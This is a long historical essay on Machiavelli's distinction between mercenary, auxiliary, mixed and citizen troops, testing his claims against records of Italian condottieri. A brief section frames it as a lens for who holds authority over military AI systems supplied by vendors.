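# Machiavelli on mercenary, auxiliary and citizen arms, and what his distinction says about military AI

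## What did Machiavelli mean by hired, lent, mixed and own troops?

Niccolò Machiavelli (1469–1527) was an official of the Republic of Florence who turned to writing about politics after he lost his post. He held that a state's safety depends on whose soldiers defend it. A state can hire troops, borrow them from another ruler, raise them from its own people, or combine these. He thought hired troops unreliable and borrowed troops worse, and he urged rulers to raise their own. Armed forces now get AI systems from private companies to do work that soldiers and staff officers used to do, which raises a similar question about whose systems they rely on.

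### The official and his wars

Machiavelli had dealt with hired captains, a foreign king's troops and a militia raised at home before he wrote about any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*, his fourteen-year public career began in 1498, when Florence appointed him Second Chancellor. Within weeks he also became secretary to the Ten, the committee that handled the republic's wars.

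The Ten had plenty to do. In 1494 Charles VIII of France had marched the length of Italy to claim the kingdom of Naples, with about 25,000 men, some 8,000 of them Swiss mercenaries. He met so little resistance that the pope joked the French had needed only chalk, to mark the houses where they would lodge. A league of Italian and foreign powers forced Charles out the next year, but his successor Louis XII took Milan in 1499 and then fought Ferdinand of Aragon over Naples, which Ferdinand won. In 1508 a coalition that included the pope, France and Spain attacked Venice, and its members were soon fighting one another. These Italian Wars continued on and off until 1559 and left Spain in control of Naples and Milan. In *The Prince*, his short book on how rulers gain and keep power, Machiavelli wrote of the early wars that Charles had overrun Italy, Louis had robbed it, Ferdinand had ravaged it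 and the Swiss had insulted it. He blamed Italy's decades of reliance on hired soldiers.

The worst result for Florence was the loss of Pisa, which it had ruled since 1406 and which rebelled in November 1494 while Charles was there. According to Ridolfi and Grayson in *First Commissions*, when Machiavelli took office, the war to retake Pisa affected nearly all the business he handled.

Much of that business consisted of coaxing hired captains to serve. *Niccolo Machiavelli (1469-1527)*, Detmold's biographical sketch of 1882, lists several examples. In November 1498 Machiavelli went to the lord of Piombino, a small ruler who served Florence for pay, to ask him to join the army outside Pisa. In March 1499 he had to go again because the lord was holding out for more money. In 1504 Gianpaolo Baglioni, another captain in Florentine pay, refused to take the field, saying he had enemies to watch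 at home in Perugia. Machiavelli then tried to hire the marquis of Mantua, but they could not agree on a price.

Borrowed troops did no better than hired ones. Florence hired Paolo Vitelli as its general in 1498 and executed him the following year after he failed to take Pisa. Louis XII then sent a force of Swiss and Gascons to help. As *FLORENCE II MACHIAVELLI* recounts, the Gascons soon deserted, the Swiss mutinied, and the king blamed Florence. Machiavelli had seen it happen, and he spent about six months on an embassy to the French court to give Florence's side.

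From December 1505 Machiavelli rode through the Florentine countryside enrolling men for a militia, the *ordinanza*, which became law a year later. Detmold presents this as the lesson he drew from the failures at Pisa. The sequence of events fits, but Detmold's sketch is admiring and treats Machiavelli as the driving force behind nearly everything Florence did. In 1512 Spanish and papal troops defeated the militia, and the Medici family, which had ruled Florence before 1494, returned to power. The new government dismissed him, and later imprisoned and tortured him on a false suspicion of conspiracy. He wrote *The Prince* at the end of 1513. Over the next several years he wrote the *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, a longer work on republics written as a commentary on the Roman historian Livy.

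### The four kinds

Chapter XII of *The Prince* contains the basic division: a ruler's forces are "either his own, or they are mercenaries, auxiliaries, or mixed".

Machiavelli never formally defines mercenaries, but the contrasts he draws make clear that he means soldiers "found and paid by you" (*The Prince*, chapter XIII) who do not otherwise belong to you. In Italy they were usually hired through a contract, the *condotta*, between a state and a captain, the *condottiere*, who raised the men and led them. Machiavelli calls such soldiers foreigners, though many of the captains were Italians and one famous early company was entirely Italian. A man from the Romagna was foreign in Florence because he was not a Florentine subject.

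Auxiliaries are troops that another ruler sends to help. Machiavelli defines them most fully in the *Discourses*, in the chapter *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics*. The other ruler sends them "under his own flag, under his own officers, and in his own pay", and the ruler who receives them, the host, has "no authority over them". Machiavelli's main example is the two legions that Rome left at Capua, in southern Italy, to protect the city. The legions plotted to seize it for themselves.

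"Auxiliary" therefore describes a relationship between troops and the state they are helping. The legions at Capua were Rome's own army but auxiliaries to the Capuans. Machiavelli also counts the force that Louis XII sent against Pisa among his examples of auxiliaries, though many of the men were Swiss mercenaries in the king's pay. These Swiss were hired troops for the king and lent troops for Florence.

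A mixed army is partly the state's own and partly hired or lent. The example in *The Prince* is France, where the king's own heavy cavalry had come to fight alongside hired Swiss infantry. Machiavelli ranks such an army well above hired or lent troops alone and well below an army entirely of one's own. "Mixed" describes the army as a whole, since each body of men inside it is still hired, lent or the state's own.

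Machiavelli defines a state's own arms as forces made up of "subjects, citizens, or dependents", and says "all others are mercenaries or auxiliaries". This is much broader than the citizen army people often associate with him. The Florentine militia recruited subjects from the countryside Florence governed, so it counts as Florence's own under this definition. "Dependents" translates *creati*, people the ruler has "made", such as followers who owe him their position. It is the loosest of the three terms and leaves some room for an outsider to become one of a ruler's own men. Machiavelli also thought that any state with people could have its own army. In the *Discourses* he writes that rulers without their own soldiers should be ashamed, because they have men but have failed to make soldiers of them.

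### Five tests

Machiavelli repeats the same few points when he defines these troops and complains about them. A reader can turn those points into five tests for telling the troops apart, though Machiavelli left no such checklist himself.

1. Who pays the troops? The state that uses mercenaries pays them. On the strict definition in the *Discourses*, the sender pays auxiliaries. A state may also pay its own soldiers, so this test cannot separate own troops from hired ones.

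2. Who appoints the officers? The sender appoints them for auxiliaries. With mercenaries the state chooses the captain, and the captain brings the rest. For a state's own army, Machiavelli wants the prince to command in person, or the republic to send one of its citizens. He admits that this is not enough by itself: Carthage put its own citizens in command of hired soldiers, who turned on the city anyway.

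3. Who can recall the troops? A republic, he writes, should recall a commander who does badly and use the laws to hold a good one to his command. The Florentine militia law of 1506 gave a similar reason for arming the republic's own men: Florence could call on them at once, punish them if they did wrong and reward them if they did well. A host can do none of this with auxiliaries. An employer can dismiss a mercenary captain on paper, but may be afraid to, in case he goes over to the enemy.

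4. Do they act as one body? Auxiliaries are "all united, all yield obedience to others". Mercenaries are "not all of one community", and their captain needs time to build up enough authority over them to harm his employer. Unity is a virtue in a state's own army and a danger in someone else's, so the answer here matters only together with the answer to test 3.

5. Where does their future lie? Mercenaries have nothing to keep them in the field except "a trifle of stipend", and their captains have careers to make elsewhere. Auxiliaries have a home and a ruler to go back to, unless they decide that they would rather keep the host's city. A state's own soldiers will go on living in the place they defend. In *The Art of War*, published in 1521, Machiavelli wanted infantry who would go to war willingly and go home even more willingly when it was over. This is the most inferential of the five, since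 he never states it as a criterion.

Suppose a small port expects an attack from the sea, and a neighbouring duke lends it three hundred archers. The duke pays them, his marshal commands them, and only the duke can order them home. They have served together for years, and their farms are in his duchy. By every test they are the duke's troops, so for the port they are auxiliaries. If the port had instead paid a captain to recruit three hundred archers wherever he could find them, they would be mercenaries. If it had armed its dockworkers and the farmers of the villages it rules, they would be its own troops.

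Now suppose the port agrees to refund the archers' wages to the duke. The result of test 1 changes, or at least becomes unclear, while the other four results stay the same. The definition in the *Discourses*, read strictly, no longer fits these men. But the port is no safer, because the archers still take their orders from the duke's marshal and will still leave when the duke says so. Machiavelli says he fears auxiliaries because the host has no authority over them, and that reason has nothing to do with wages. I doubt he would have called the archers mercenaries because of a refund. Tests 2 and 3, which concern command, should therefore count for more than test 1 when the results conflict.

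The Swiss are a real case in which the tests give different results. The French king paid them, so Machiavelli classes them as mercenaries. But they also came from one armed people with interests of its own. In letters of August 1513 to his friend Francesco Vettori, he warned that victory had given them a taste for fighting on their own behalf, and he thought they were close to becoming the arbiters of Italy. This danger is much closer to what he feared from auxiliaries than to what he expected of an ordinary hired company.

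### The neglected category

The philosopher Sean Erwin complains that commentators mostly concentrate on Machiavelli's scorn for mercenaries, and either leave auxiliaries out or treat the two as a single problem, "the arms of others". Erwin (2022) examines the distinction between them at book length in *Machiavelli and the Problems of Military Force*. Earlier, in *The Metabolism of the State*, Erwin (2015) argued that Machiavelli's account of auxiliaries is subtler than it looks, because he considers them both from the prince's position, as an instrument for projecting power, and from the people's, as a force that exposes the state's plans to chance.

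The complaint seems fair, and examples are easy to find. Detmold calls the troops that Louis XII lent to Florence "rapacious mercenaries", though Machiavelli classed them as auxiliaries. Machiavelli is partly to blame for the confusion. In chapter XII of *The Prince* he condemns both mercenaries and auxiliaries as "disunited", but one chapter later he says that auxiliaries are dangerous precisely because they are united. Anyone who stops at chapter XII will think there is only one kind of bad army. The difference matters because mercenaries may not fight hard enough for their employer, while the danger with auxiliaries is that they may fight very well for somebody else.

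### Some terms for AI

An AI model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. The company that supplies an AI system is the vendor, and the state whose armed forces use it is the client. A hosted model runs on machines that the vendor controls, so the client can send it requests and receive answers but never holds the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to run and modify. Armed forces can use either kind for work that soldiers or staff once did, from selecting targets to operating weapons, and the question is who holds authority over the system while it does that work.

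## Why did he expect hired troops to fail in war and turn ambitious in peace?

Machiavelli expected hired troops to run when a serious enemy appeared, because ordinary soldiers had little reason to risk their lives. He also expected them to turn on their employer if they won or once the war was over, because their captains had careers of their own to make. He makes a further argument, most fully in *The Art of War*, about anyone who has no living except war.

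### Pay and the risk of death

Machiavelli argues that only pay keeps ordinary hired soldiers in the field, and that pay is too small a reason to die, so they leave when the fighting starts. He repeats the argument in the *Discourses*, in the chapter *That men fighting in their own cause make good and resolute soldiers*, where he also says that hired men lack attachment to the person they fight for. He thinks a ruler can expect that attachment only from his own subjects.

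His evidence for this is odd because all the soldiers in it are Romans. Roman armies won under the consuls, lost under the decemvirs (a board of ten who took over the government in the fifth century BC), and won again once the board fell. Machiavelli explains that under the decemvirs the soldiers were as brave as ever but no longer cared to exert themselves. The example shows that goodwill matters to an army and that a state's own soldiers can lose it, but it doesn't show that foreigners can't have it.

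A simple inequality captures the reasoning about pay. A hired soldier stands and fights if

P + F > d × L

where P is the pay he would forfeit by running, F is the value of the future contracts he would forfeit with his reputation, d is his chance of dying in the battle, and L is what he would lose by dying. Machiavelli's version leaves out F.

Suppose a soldier earns 10 florins a month on a three-month contract, so P is 30. He values his life at 2,000 florins, and one man in fifty will die in the coming battle, so the risk costs him 40. On pay alone he leaves. If standing firm would bring him later contracts worth 25 florins, the left side rises to 55 and he fights. If one man in twenty will die, the risk costs him 100 florins and he leaves despite the later contracts. (He collects on those contracts only if he survives, but at these odds the correction is tiny.) Only the pay and contract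 length are realistic. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2020) puts average pay for ordinary soldiers at six to fifteen florins a month and the usual contract at two to six months.

The inequality also makes sense of the claim in *The Prince* that hired troops seemed brave against one another but collapsed when foreigners came. Machiavelli complains that the captains had agreed to make war safe. Their men took prisoners instead of killing, released them without ransom, and did not attack at night or campaign in winter. If that is true, which historians dispute, d was very small in Italian wars, and a modest wage was enough to keep men in the field until they faced the French and Swiss, who had made no such agreement.

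So the first step fails as a general rule, because hired men can have more at stake than this month's wage. How much more depends on their contracts. In *Private Military Companies from Renaissance Italy to Modern Day Afghanistan*, Brauer describes Italian contracts as attempts to give captains and cities the same interests. Bonuses were common, such as double pay for the first man over a city wall, and cities came to want longer contracts with proven captains. Leeson and Piano are more pessimistic. They argue that captains rarely served the same employer twice in a row, so reputation did less to restrain them, and that employers had trouble monitoring their troops. City officials inspected the companies every week or two, but they could count only men, horses and weapons.

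Brauer adds that soldiers preferred captains who kept them out of harm's way. A captain therefore needed a reputation among cities for fighting and among recruits for not fighting too much, and the second reputation could undermine the first.

Machiavelli thought money could help motivate soldiers. Law & Liberty's *The Militant Machiavelli*, a review of Christopher Lynch's book *Machiavelli on War*, reports that he ranked private profit with self-preservation as a reason for soldiers to hold firm. He wanted to stop them from sending their pay home, so that they would keep it with them and risk losing it.

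Machiavelli did not think hired soldiers were unusually cowardly. In chapter XVII of *The Prince*, he describes people in general as "fuggitori de' pericoli, cupidi di guadagno" (fleeing danger and greedy for gain). He says they promise a ruler their lives while the need is far off, then turn away when it comes close. He writes that fear of punishment keeps them loyal better than love does.

That suggests adding the punishment for desertion to the left side of the inequality. Suppose a man who runs can expect a punishment that he would pay 60 florins to avoid. For the soldier facing one-in-twenty odds, standing is now worth 115 florins and leaving is worth 100. A state can usually find a deserter who farms in one of its own villages, but it will have more trouble finding a hired man who has crossed the border. This is a better reason to prefer subjects than the claim about attachment, though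 it is not conclusive. Machiavelli's own example of fear at work is Hannibal, whose huge army of many peoples fought in foreign lands without ever quarrelling. He credits Hannibal's "inhuman cruelty", which apparently worked even on men who were not Hannibal's subjects.

Machiavelli also objected to the kind of men who signed up. A ruler can conscript subjects who would rather stay at home, but he can take only volunteers from other countries. In *The Seven Books on the Art of War*, Machiavelli calls these volunteers the worst men of a province, idle and irreligious, many of them gamblers. Even among subjects, he did not want an army made up only of volunteers. He preferred a mixture of willingness and compulsion, in which men served mainly out of respect for the ruler.

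### The able captain and the unable one

The danger with ordinary hired soldiers is that they fight too little, but Machiavelli thinks an employer should also worry about a captain who fights well. An able captain will seek his own greatness, either by oppressing his employer or by attacking others against the employer's wishes, while an incapable one will lose the war.

*The Prince* overstates this dilemma by saying that able captains "always" aspire to their own greatness. An able captain might become greater through loyal service than through treachery, especially if he wants more contracts. The dilemma is also hard to reconcile with the argument about pay, since a captain would struggle to conquer a state with men who won't risk death for their wages. Machiavelli does not address this, but his argument suggests an answer. An employer who relies on hired troops has few others, so turning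 on him may be much safer than fighting his enemies, and the captain can offer his men a share of a city.

Francesco Sforza is Machiavelli's main example of the able captain. After the duke of Milan died, the Milanese hired Sforza against Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448, joined forces with them against Milan, and became its duke in 1450. Machiavelli partly admired him for it. In chapter XIV of *The Prince*, he writes that Sforza rose from private man to duke because he was armed, and that his sons lost that rank because they avoided the hardships of war. *War and Foreign Affairs in Machiavelli's Florentine Histories* (2012) argues that the rise of captains like Sforza drives the whole narrative of Machiavelli's later history of Florence. Philip of Macedon is an older but weaker example. Machiavelli says Philip took away the liberty of Thebes after serving as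 its captain, but according to the notes to Harvey Mansfield's translation of *The Prince*, Philip does not appear to have been a mercenary captain.

The count of Carmagnola shows why an employer can't simply dismiss a captain. He won victories for Venice over the duke of Milan and then lost interest in the war. The Venetians decided they could not win with him, because he no longer wanted to, and could not let him go without losing what he had gained for them, so they put him to death in 1432. This supports Machiavelli's general distrust but doesn't fit his dilemma, because as Machiavelli tells it, Carmagnola was an able man who stopped trying, and he neither seized power nor lost the war through incompetence. Machiavelli's examples of incompetence are the later captains, under whom Venice had to fear losing territory. At Vailà in 1509, he writes, Venice lost in one day what it had taken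 eight hundred years to acquire.

Machiavelli knew the case of Paolo Vitelli at first hand. Lodone (2014) recounts it in *Vitelli, Paolo*. Florence sent Vitelli against Pisa in June 1498, and he quickly took several smaller places, but his plan to encircle the city was too slow for his employers. He laid siege on 1 August 1499 and captured the fortress of Stampace ten days later. Then he hesitated. The Pisans repaired their defences, reinforcements arrived from Lucca, malaria weakened his army, and he withdrew. Florence arrested him on 28 September and beheaded him three days later, although he had confessed nothing under torture and his papers contained no proof of treason. Piero Parenti, a Florentine chronicler, recorded the advice the city followed, which was that it should not have arrested Vitelli but, having done so, should not release him.

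Machiavelli had written some of the dispatches that led to the arrest. On 5 October 1499 he defended the execution in an angry letter to an official in Lucca, saying that Vitelli deserved "infinite punishment" whether he was corrupt or incapable. That is already close to the dilemma of *The Prince*, but in the book he used the case to show the danger of a hired captain who succeeds. He left out the treason charge and asked what would have happened if Vitelli had taken Pisa. Florence would have had no defence if Vitelli had then gone over to its enemies, and if it had kept him, it would have had to obey him.

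### No income in peace

*The Art of War* is a dialogue in which Fabrizio Colonna, a nobleman and general, explains military matters to some young Florentines. In the first book he argues that no good man can make war his profession. The profession provides no income in peacetime, so a man who lives by it must either hope that the war goes on or take enough during it to live on afterwards. Hoping for war leads captains into deception, and taking enough to live on leads to the robbery and murder of friends as well as enemies. A king whose infantry have no other trade has to "make war always, or pay them always", or risk losing his kingdom to them. No king can do either forever, so the risk remains.

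Fabrizio's cases are mostly about soldiers left unemployed by peace. When earlier Italian wars ended, discharged soldiers formed companies that sacked the countryside and extorted money from towns. When Carthage's first war with Rome ended, its soldiers chose two leaders of their own and began a war that was more dangerous to Carthage than the one with Rome. *The Prince* also describes this revolt. In some English versions the soldiers crush the city, but in the Italian they only come close to doing so. *Ancient Mediterranean Mercenaries* (2026) warns, however, that translators often use "mercenary" for ancient soldiers who do not fit the modern definition. Sforza appears in the dialogue too, which adds that his motive for betraying Milan was to live honourably in peacetime.

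The prospect of future contracts gives a hired soldier only a limited reason to fight well, because winning the war would end the need for him. A captain who wants to be hired again therefore has reason to fight well enough to keep his reputation, but not so well that he ends the war. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli’s take on mercenaries*, Alexander Lee, a historian of Renaissance Italy, quotes Machiavelli's complaint that the captains "turned war into a technique for wasting so much time" that both sides generally lost.

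One of the young men, Cosimo Rucellai, objects that many soldiers are paid in peacetime, since princes keep commanders on retainer and cavalry in the garrisons. Fabrizio replies that these posts are few compared with the numbers a war requires, that the infantry all go home, and that keeping cavalry on is itself a corrupt practice. His answer depends on how much a state can afford. Leeson and Piano note that Italian states could not support standing armies until the fifteenth century, when their finances and administration grew strong enough. So "one cannot pay always" was becoming less true by the time Machiavelli was writing, at least for a smaller force.

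Fabrizio's argument also applies to citizens. He makes the same complaint about Pompey and Caesar, Romans whom he calls valiant but not good, because war had become their profession. He prefers Regulus, who commanded an army in Africa and asked the Senate for leave to go home and look after his farm. Later he extends the complaint to the Praetorian Guard, the emperors' troops at Rome. A full-time army recruited entirely from citizens would meet the definition of a state's own arms in *The Prince* but would still be open to Fabrizio's objection. His own position is somewhat awkward too. When Cosimo calls war Fabrizio's profession, Fabrizio answers that his profession is governing his subjects, and he concedes that a wise republic would not pay retainers like the one he draws.

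### Hawkwood and the problem of proof

Florence and Venice had expanded for generations with hired captains, most of whom had not made themselves princes. Machiavelli saw that this counted against his argument, and he answered that Florence had been lucky. Some of its able captains did not win, some had rivals to hold them back, and others took their ambitions elsewhere. The English captain John Hawkwood, who died in Florence in 1394, was one of those who did not win. Machiavelli says that since Hawkwood did not conquer, "his fidelity cannot be proved", but that everyone will admit Florence would have been at his mercy if he had.

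Almost any mercenary captain's career can be made to fit Machiavelli's thesis. A captain who loses a battle or seizes a state confirms it. If he serves loyally but never wins a great victory, a defender of the thesis can say he never had the chance to betray anyone. If he wins and remains loyal, the defender can say he must have had a rival or a better prize elsewhere. To refute Machiavelli, a historian would need a captain who won decisively, faced no rival, had nothing to gain elsewhere and still obeyed, and few careers meet all these conditions.

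The thesis is more convincing as a claim about the employer's position. Florence would have been at Hawkwood's mercy after a great victory whether or not he took advantage of it. A historian can check this by asking whether the city had other troops, whether it could dismiss him without losing its conquests, and whether he had a rival of similar strength. Machiavelli says that the elder Sforza and the followers of the captain Braccio kept watch on each other, which was a restraint even if Florence had done nothing to create it. On this reading, able captains will not always betray their employers, but an employer who relies on one has little protection if the captain tries to. This claim is weaker than the one in *The Prince* and much easier to believe. It also fits the notes to *War and Foreign Affairs in Machiavelli's Florentine Histories*, according to which Machiavelli blamed Italy's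 ruin on relying on hired troops for many years but allowed that a ruler might need them for a time.

### Recall and law

Machiavelli raises the objection that anyone with weapons in his hands will behave like this, mercenary or not. He answers that a prince can command in person, and that a republic can control a citizen commander through recall and law. He does not argue that citizens are better people. In W. K. Marriott's widely used translation, the laws keep a good commander from leaving his post. But the Italian, "che non passi el segno", means "so that he does not overstep the mark", so the law limits the commander's power.

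Hired captains had legal limits too. Brauer describes loyalty clauses and provisions for binding arbitration in their contracts, and Venice was free on paper to dismiss Carmagnola. But a hired captain's company can leave with him when he is dismissed, whereas citizen soldiers stay when the republic recalls the citizen who commands them. Recall therefore works only if the soldiers will obey the state against their own commander, and putting a citizen in charge of hired troops, as Carthage did, does not ensure that.

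Leeson and Piano argue instead that armed citizens threaten a ruler more than mercenaries do, because citizens know how the city works and care who runs it, while foreigners want their money and move on. Citizen militias overthrew the rulers of Florence in 1250 and Genoa in 1257. In their model, a ruler chooses the share of citizens in his army, knowing that citizens who oppose him may depose him and that mercenaries will steal from him. If an all-mercenary army would cost him half his wealth and 40 per cent of citizens support him, he does best with an army that is one-third citizens. Once two-thirds support him, he should arm only citizens. As the model predicts, stable Venice kept its citizen forces while unstable Florence turned to mercenaries, but these are only two cities and the evidence is qualitative. The model also assumes that mercenaries never try to take the state, so it doesn't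 answer the example of Sforza, who did.

The two sides partly fear different losses. The militia of 1250 removed a ruling elite and set up Florence's first popular government, which was a disaster for the rulers but perhaps not for the city. Machiavelli feared that the city would lose its freedom, and Fabrizio argues in *The Art of War* that hired troops make this more likely. He says a city that uses them must fear both the foreigners and its own ambitious citizens, because an ambitious citizen can corrupt foreign soldiers more easily than citizen soldiers and then use them against people who have no weapons. As evidence, he says that Rome stayed free for four hundred years and Sparta for eight hundred when they were armed, while many disarmed cities stayed free for less than forty. He does not name the disarmed cities, and he leaves out any armed ones that lost their freedom quickly.

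## Were Italy's hired captains as bad as Machiavelli said?

Italy's hired captains were better than Machiavelli said, judging by the pay registers, contracts and letters that historians have since examined. Men did die in their battles, and many captains served the same city for years. Florence, the employer Machiavelli knew best, was unusually bad at managing them. But some captains ignored or overthrew their employers, and contracts did little to protect a city when that happened.

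### Deaths at Zagonara and Anghiari

Machiavelli's best-known evidence that hired soldiers barely fought is his account of two battles in the *History of Florence*, which he finished in 1525. In 1424 a Florentine army tried to relieve Zagonara, a castle in the Romagna that was about to surrender to the duke of Milan. The men marched for hours through mud and heavy rain, met a fresh enemy and soon fled. Machiavelli says only three of them died, when the captain Lodovico degli Obizzi and two of his followers fell off their horses and drowned in the mud. In 1440 Florence, Venice and the pope defeated the Milanese at Anghiari, in eastern Tuscany. Machiavelli says one man died there, after falling from his horse. Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review*, which discusses a modern study of Anghiari, traces the battle's reputation as trivial to that passage.

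Michele Attendolo led a hired company on the winning Florentine side, and his treasurer, Francesco di Viviano, remembered the battle differently. *Il prezzo della guerra* (Orlandi, 2018) studies Attendolo's account books. Francesco wrote a short account of the battle on the cover of one book that mentions many dead on both sides. He wanted to glorify Attendolo, so he had a reason to make the fight sound hard. But the payment entries inside the book also mention three wounded men. A lance struck one of them, Todaro of Lecce, in the chest. He had his breastplate repaired in Florence and spent two florins on an offering to the Madonna in thanks.

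Modern estimates of the dead at Anghiari range from 70 to 900. The lowest is 10 on the Florentine side and 60 on the Milanese, with 600 wounded in all. The highest is from Michael Mallett, whose *Mercenaries and their Masters* (1974) is still the standard survey of Italian warfare in the period. Orlandi thinks the lower estimate covers only cavalry and that Mallett's probably includes infantry and support troops. She does not think the records allow a precise figure.

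The gap between the death estimates matters for Machiavelli's argument about pay. About 12,000 cavalry and 8,000 infantry were at Anghiari, so a man's risk of dying was roughly one in 175 on the lower estimate (counting cavalry only) and one in 22 on Mallett's. A soldier who values his life at 2,000 florins and has 30 florins of wages at stake would run a risk worth about 11 florins in the first case and about 90 in the second. His wages are enough to hold him only at the lower risk, where Machiavelli can say that such courage took little money to buy. If the risk was one in 22, something else must have kept men fighting for the three hours or more that the battle lasted.

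The evidence on Zagonara is thinner. *The Myth of Unbloody Zagonora* (Beach Combing, 2014), a history blog post, quotes one writer who called the battle a "miserable slaughter" of the Florentines, and a letter of the time that names Obizzi and a second captain among the dead, along with "many others". The post gives no full references, and neither source gives a number of deaths. These sources make Machiavelli's count of three deaths doubtful, but they don't support another figure.

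Death counts from this period generally call for caution. In *Counting the Dead*, Gagné (2014) reports that heralds in northern Europe counted dead soldiers, while Italian record keepers registered deaths among the public. He also finds that people used casualty numbers to argue political cases, and Machiavelli had a political case to make.

Even if few men died, that doesn't prove the captains had agreed to spare one another. Beach Combing points out that plate armour made horsemen easy to knock down but very hard to kill, and that a live prisoner was worth a ransom. Employers also often chose the slow, indecisive wars that Machiavelli blamed on captains. Caferro (2017), in *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure*, finds that fourteenth-century Florence was very reluctant to risk open battle, because a city that lost its army had to pay for a new one. It preferred sieges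 and tried to make its enemies run out of money.

Hired cavalry could also fight a savage battle. The army Florence sent against Pisa in 1341 consisted mainly of 2,000 mercenaries, with no more than 40 citizen horsemen. A source quoted in the subtitle of Nardone's *San Pietro a Vico (Lucca), 2 October 1341* (2026) called the battle the cruellest and harshest in Italy for a long time. This was eighty years before Zagonara, and captains may have grown more careful in between. But Albright, reviewing Mallett's book in *Michael Mallett, Mercenaries and their Masters*, says the many violent deaths of captains in Mallett's account show that Machiavelli was clearly exaggerating.

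### What a captain promised

A *condotta* was a detailed contract. Sposato (2026), in *Storia Militare Medievale*, uses Florentine records from about 1400 to 1430, in which contracts give the starting date, the length and type of service, the unit size and the pay. Most of the contracts he describes ran for four or six months, though a few lasted one month and some a year.

Florence's military code of 1337, which Caferro describes, sets out the rules that went with such contracts. Officials paid the soldiers at the start of each month and inspected them two days later, checking names and equipment against a list. They deducted fines for failing the inspection from the soldiers' wages. A cavalry captain had to keep a horse worth 50 florins, and a foreign soldier needed a guarantor who would answer for him in case of fraud. Nobody could serve for more than six months without fresh approval.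 Leeson and Piano add that captains promised to tell their employer before accepting another offer and not to work for their employer's enemies, though many broke these promises. A city could also pay a retainer to a captain it especially wanted, and Florence put John Hawkwood on a permanent one in 1378.

The accounts Orlandi used show what such terms were worth in practice. In May 1439 Attendolo agreed to bring his cousin Francesco Sforza 400 lances (units of two horsemen and a page) and 250 infantry for three months. Sforza would pay 6 florins a month for each lance, 2 for each infantryman and 400 to Attendolo. In August they renewed the contract for sixteen months, with more men and at 8 florins a lance. Orlandi thinks Sforza accepted the higher price because his lands were in danger and only Attendolo could reach them quickly.

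Employers often failed to keep their side of the bargain. Attendolo's men pawned arms and armour to buy food for the winter. By the spring of 1440 their pay was so late that he threatened several times to withdraw, while soldiers on the Florentine side plundered the countryside they had come to defend. This looks a lot like a dispute over unpaid wages, though Machiavelli would have called it typical of mercenaries. Late pay may also have helped to hold the company together, since a man who left gave up whatever he was owed.

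### Who came back

The best evidence against the charge of disloyalty is that Florence kept hiring the same people. Caferro compared the mercenary captains in three Florentine armies with earlier pay records.

| Army | Mercenary captains | Had already served Florence |
|---|---|---|
| 1351, against Milan | 40 | 22 (55%), several for nearly ten years |
| 1369, against Milan | 94 | 63 (67%), for at least four years |
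| 1376, against the papacy | 45 | 33 (73%), most for at least five years |

This conflicts with Leeson and Piano's statement that captains rarely served the same employer twice in a row. They took it from a general account of Italian mercenaries, while Caferro worked from the city's own budgets, so his figures are better evidence for Florence. But a captain who had betrayed the city would not usually be back on its payroll, so the table can't show how many captains betrayed it.

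The German captain Gottfried Roher shows how hard it is to classify a whole career as loyal or disloyal. Florence hired him for six months in 1334 and kept renewing his contract for twenty years, through wars with three different enemies and two changes of government. In 1354 he joined a band of freelance soldiers, led by the Provençal adventurer Fra Moriale, that extorted a large bribe from Florence.

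Small units also help to explain the good record. Florence built its armies mainly from groups of twenty to twenty-five men, too few for their captain to threaten a city. After a heavy defeat in 1369, it hired three much larger companies, each with at least 170 lances. By its next war it had gone back mostly to small ones, because it feared the damage a big company could do by deserting. Florentine officials evidently shared some of Machiavelli's worries, and they got reliable service partly by keeping captains weak.

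Machiavelli thought nobody could prove Hawkwood's fidelity, but Hawkwood once turned down a bribe from his employer's enemy, which is some proof. In 1364 he led Pisa's army to the walls of Florence. The Florentines saved themselves by bribing the English company he led and a German one, but Hawkwood refused their money and stayed with Pisa. A few years later, while commanding Milanese troops, he turned down an offer from Florence and defeated its army at Cascina. By the late 1380s he was working consistently for Florence, and Caferro credits him with its survival against Milan. This record does not settle what he would have done if he had conquered Florence's rivals and no other army stood in his way. The soldiers who took the bribe also weaken the defence of hired captains, since an honest captain was not much use to Pisa if his men could be bought.

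Machiavelli's case is stronger against captains with thousands of men and ambitions of their own. Anghiari gave him a good example, regardless of how many people died there. In Orlandi's account, the Milanese commander, Niccolò Piccinino, left the war in Tuscany to try to become lord of Perugia. When that failed, the duke of Milan, who was under attack at home, wanted him back immediately but could not make him come. Piccinino attacked at Anghiari instead, and lost.

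In the same year Francesco Sforza, who was fighting for Venice and its allies, asked for permission to leave Lombardy and protect his own lands further south. The doge refused and Sforza stayed. Ten years later he had betrayed Milan and become its duke. An employer could have learned very little from his obedience in 1440 about what he would do once he had a chance to take a state for himself. Captains like these also had soldiers who were used to following them from one employer to the next. Some of Attendolo's men served with him under Florence, the pope and Sforza, and left only when the company broke up in 1448.

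Few captains ever had such a chance, and much of the army around them was not foreign. Caferro counts 3,961 infantry from the countryside and territory under Florentine rule in the force that Florence sent against Pistoia in 1302, and 1,058 from elsewhere. In 1350, officials deliberately recruited infantry captains from mountain villages for a war in the Apennines. Sposato has identified more than 800 Florentines who did military service in the first three decades of the fifteenth century, when the city supposedly left its fighting to outsiders. In Machiavelli's terms, these were mixed armies. He was closer to the truth about the cavalry, which was almost entirely hired by the 1340s.

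### Florence and Venice as employers

Machiavelli generalised about mercenaries after working for fourteen years for Florence, which may have been their worst major employer. According to Albright, Mallett found that Florence had the least developed military institutions of the main Italian states and was the least faithful to its captains, so each side distrusted the other. The execution of Paolo Vitelli is unlikely to have reassured other captains considering an offer from Florence.

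Venice did more to keep its captains. From the late fourteenth century it needed larger armies for longer wars, and Leeson and Piano describe how it extended contracts from a few months to a few years and made renewal almost automatic. It gave captains pensions that also covered their families, land to settle on, citizenship and in some cases noble rank. Venice and Milan also kept forces under contract in peacetime. These measures dealt with two of Machiavelli's complaints, that hired men had no income without war and nothing to lose if the state fell. A captain with a Venetian estate and a son in a government post could lose both if Venice fell. Such a captain was becoming one of the "dependents" whom Machiavelli counted among a state's own forces.

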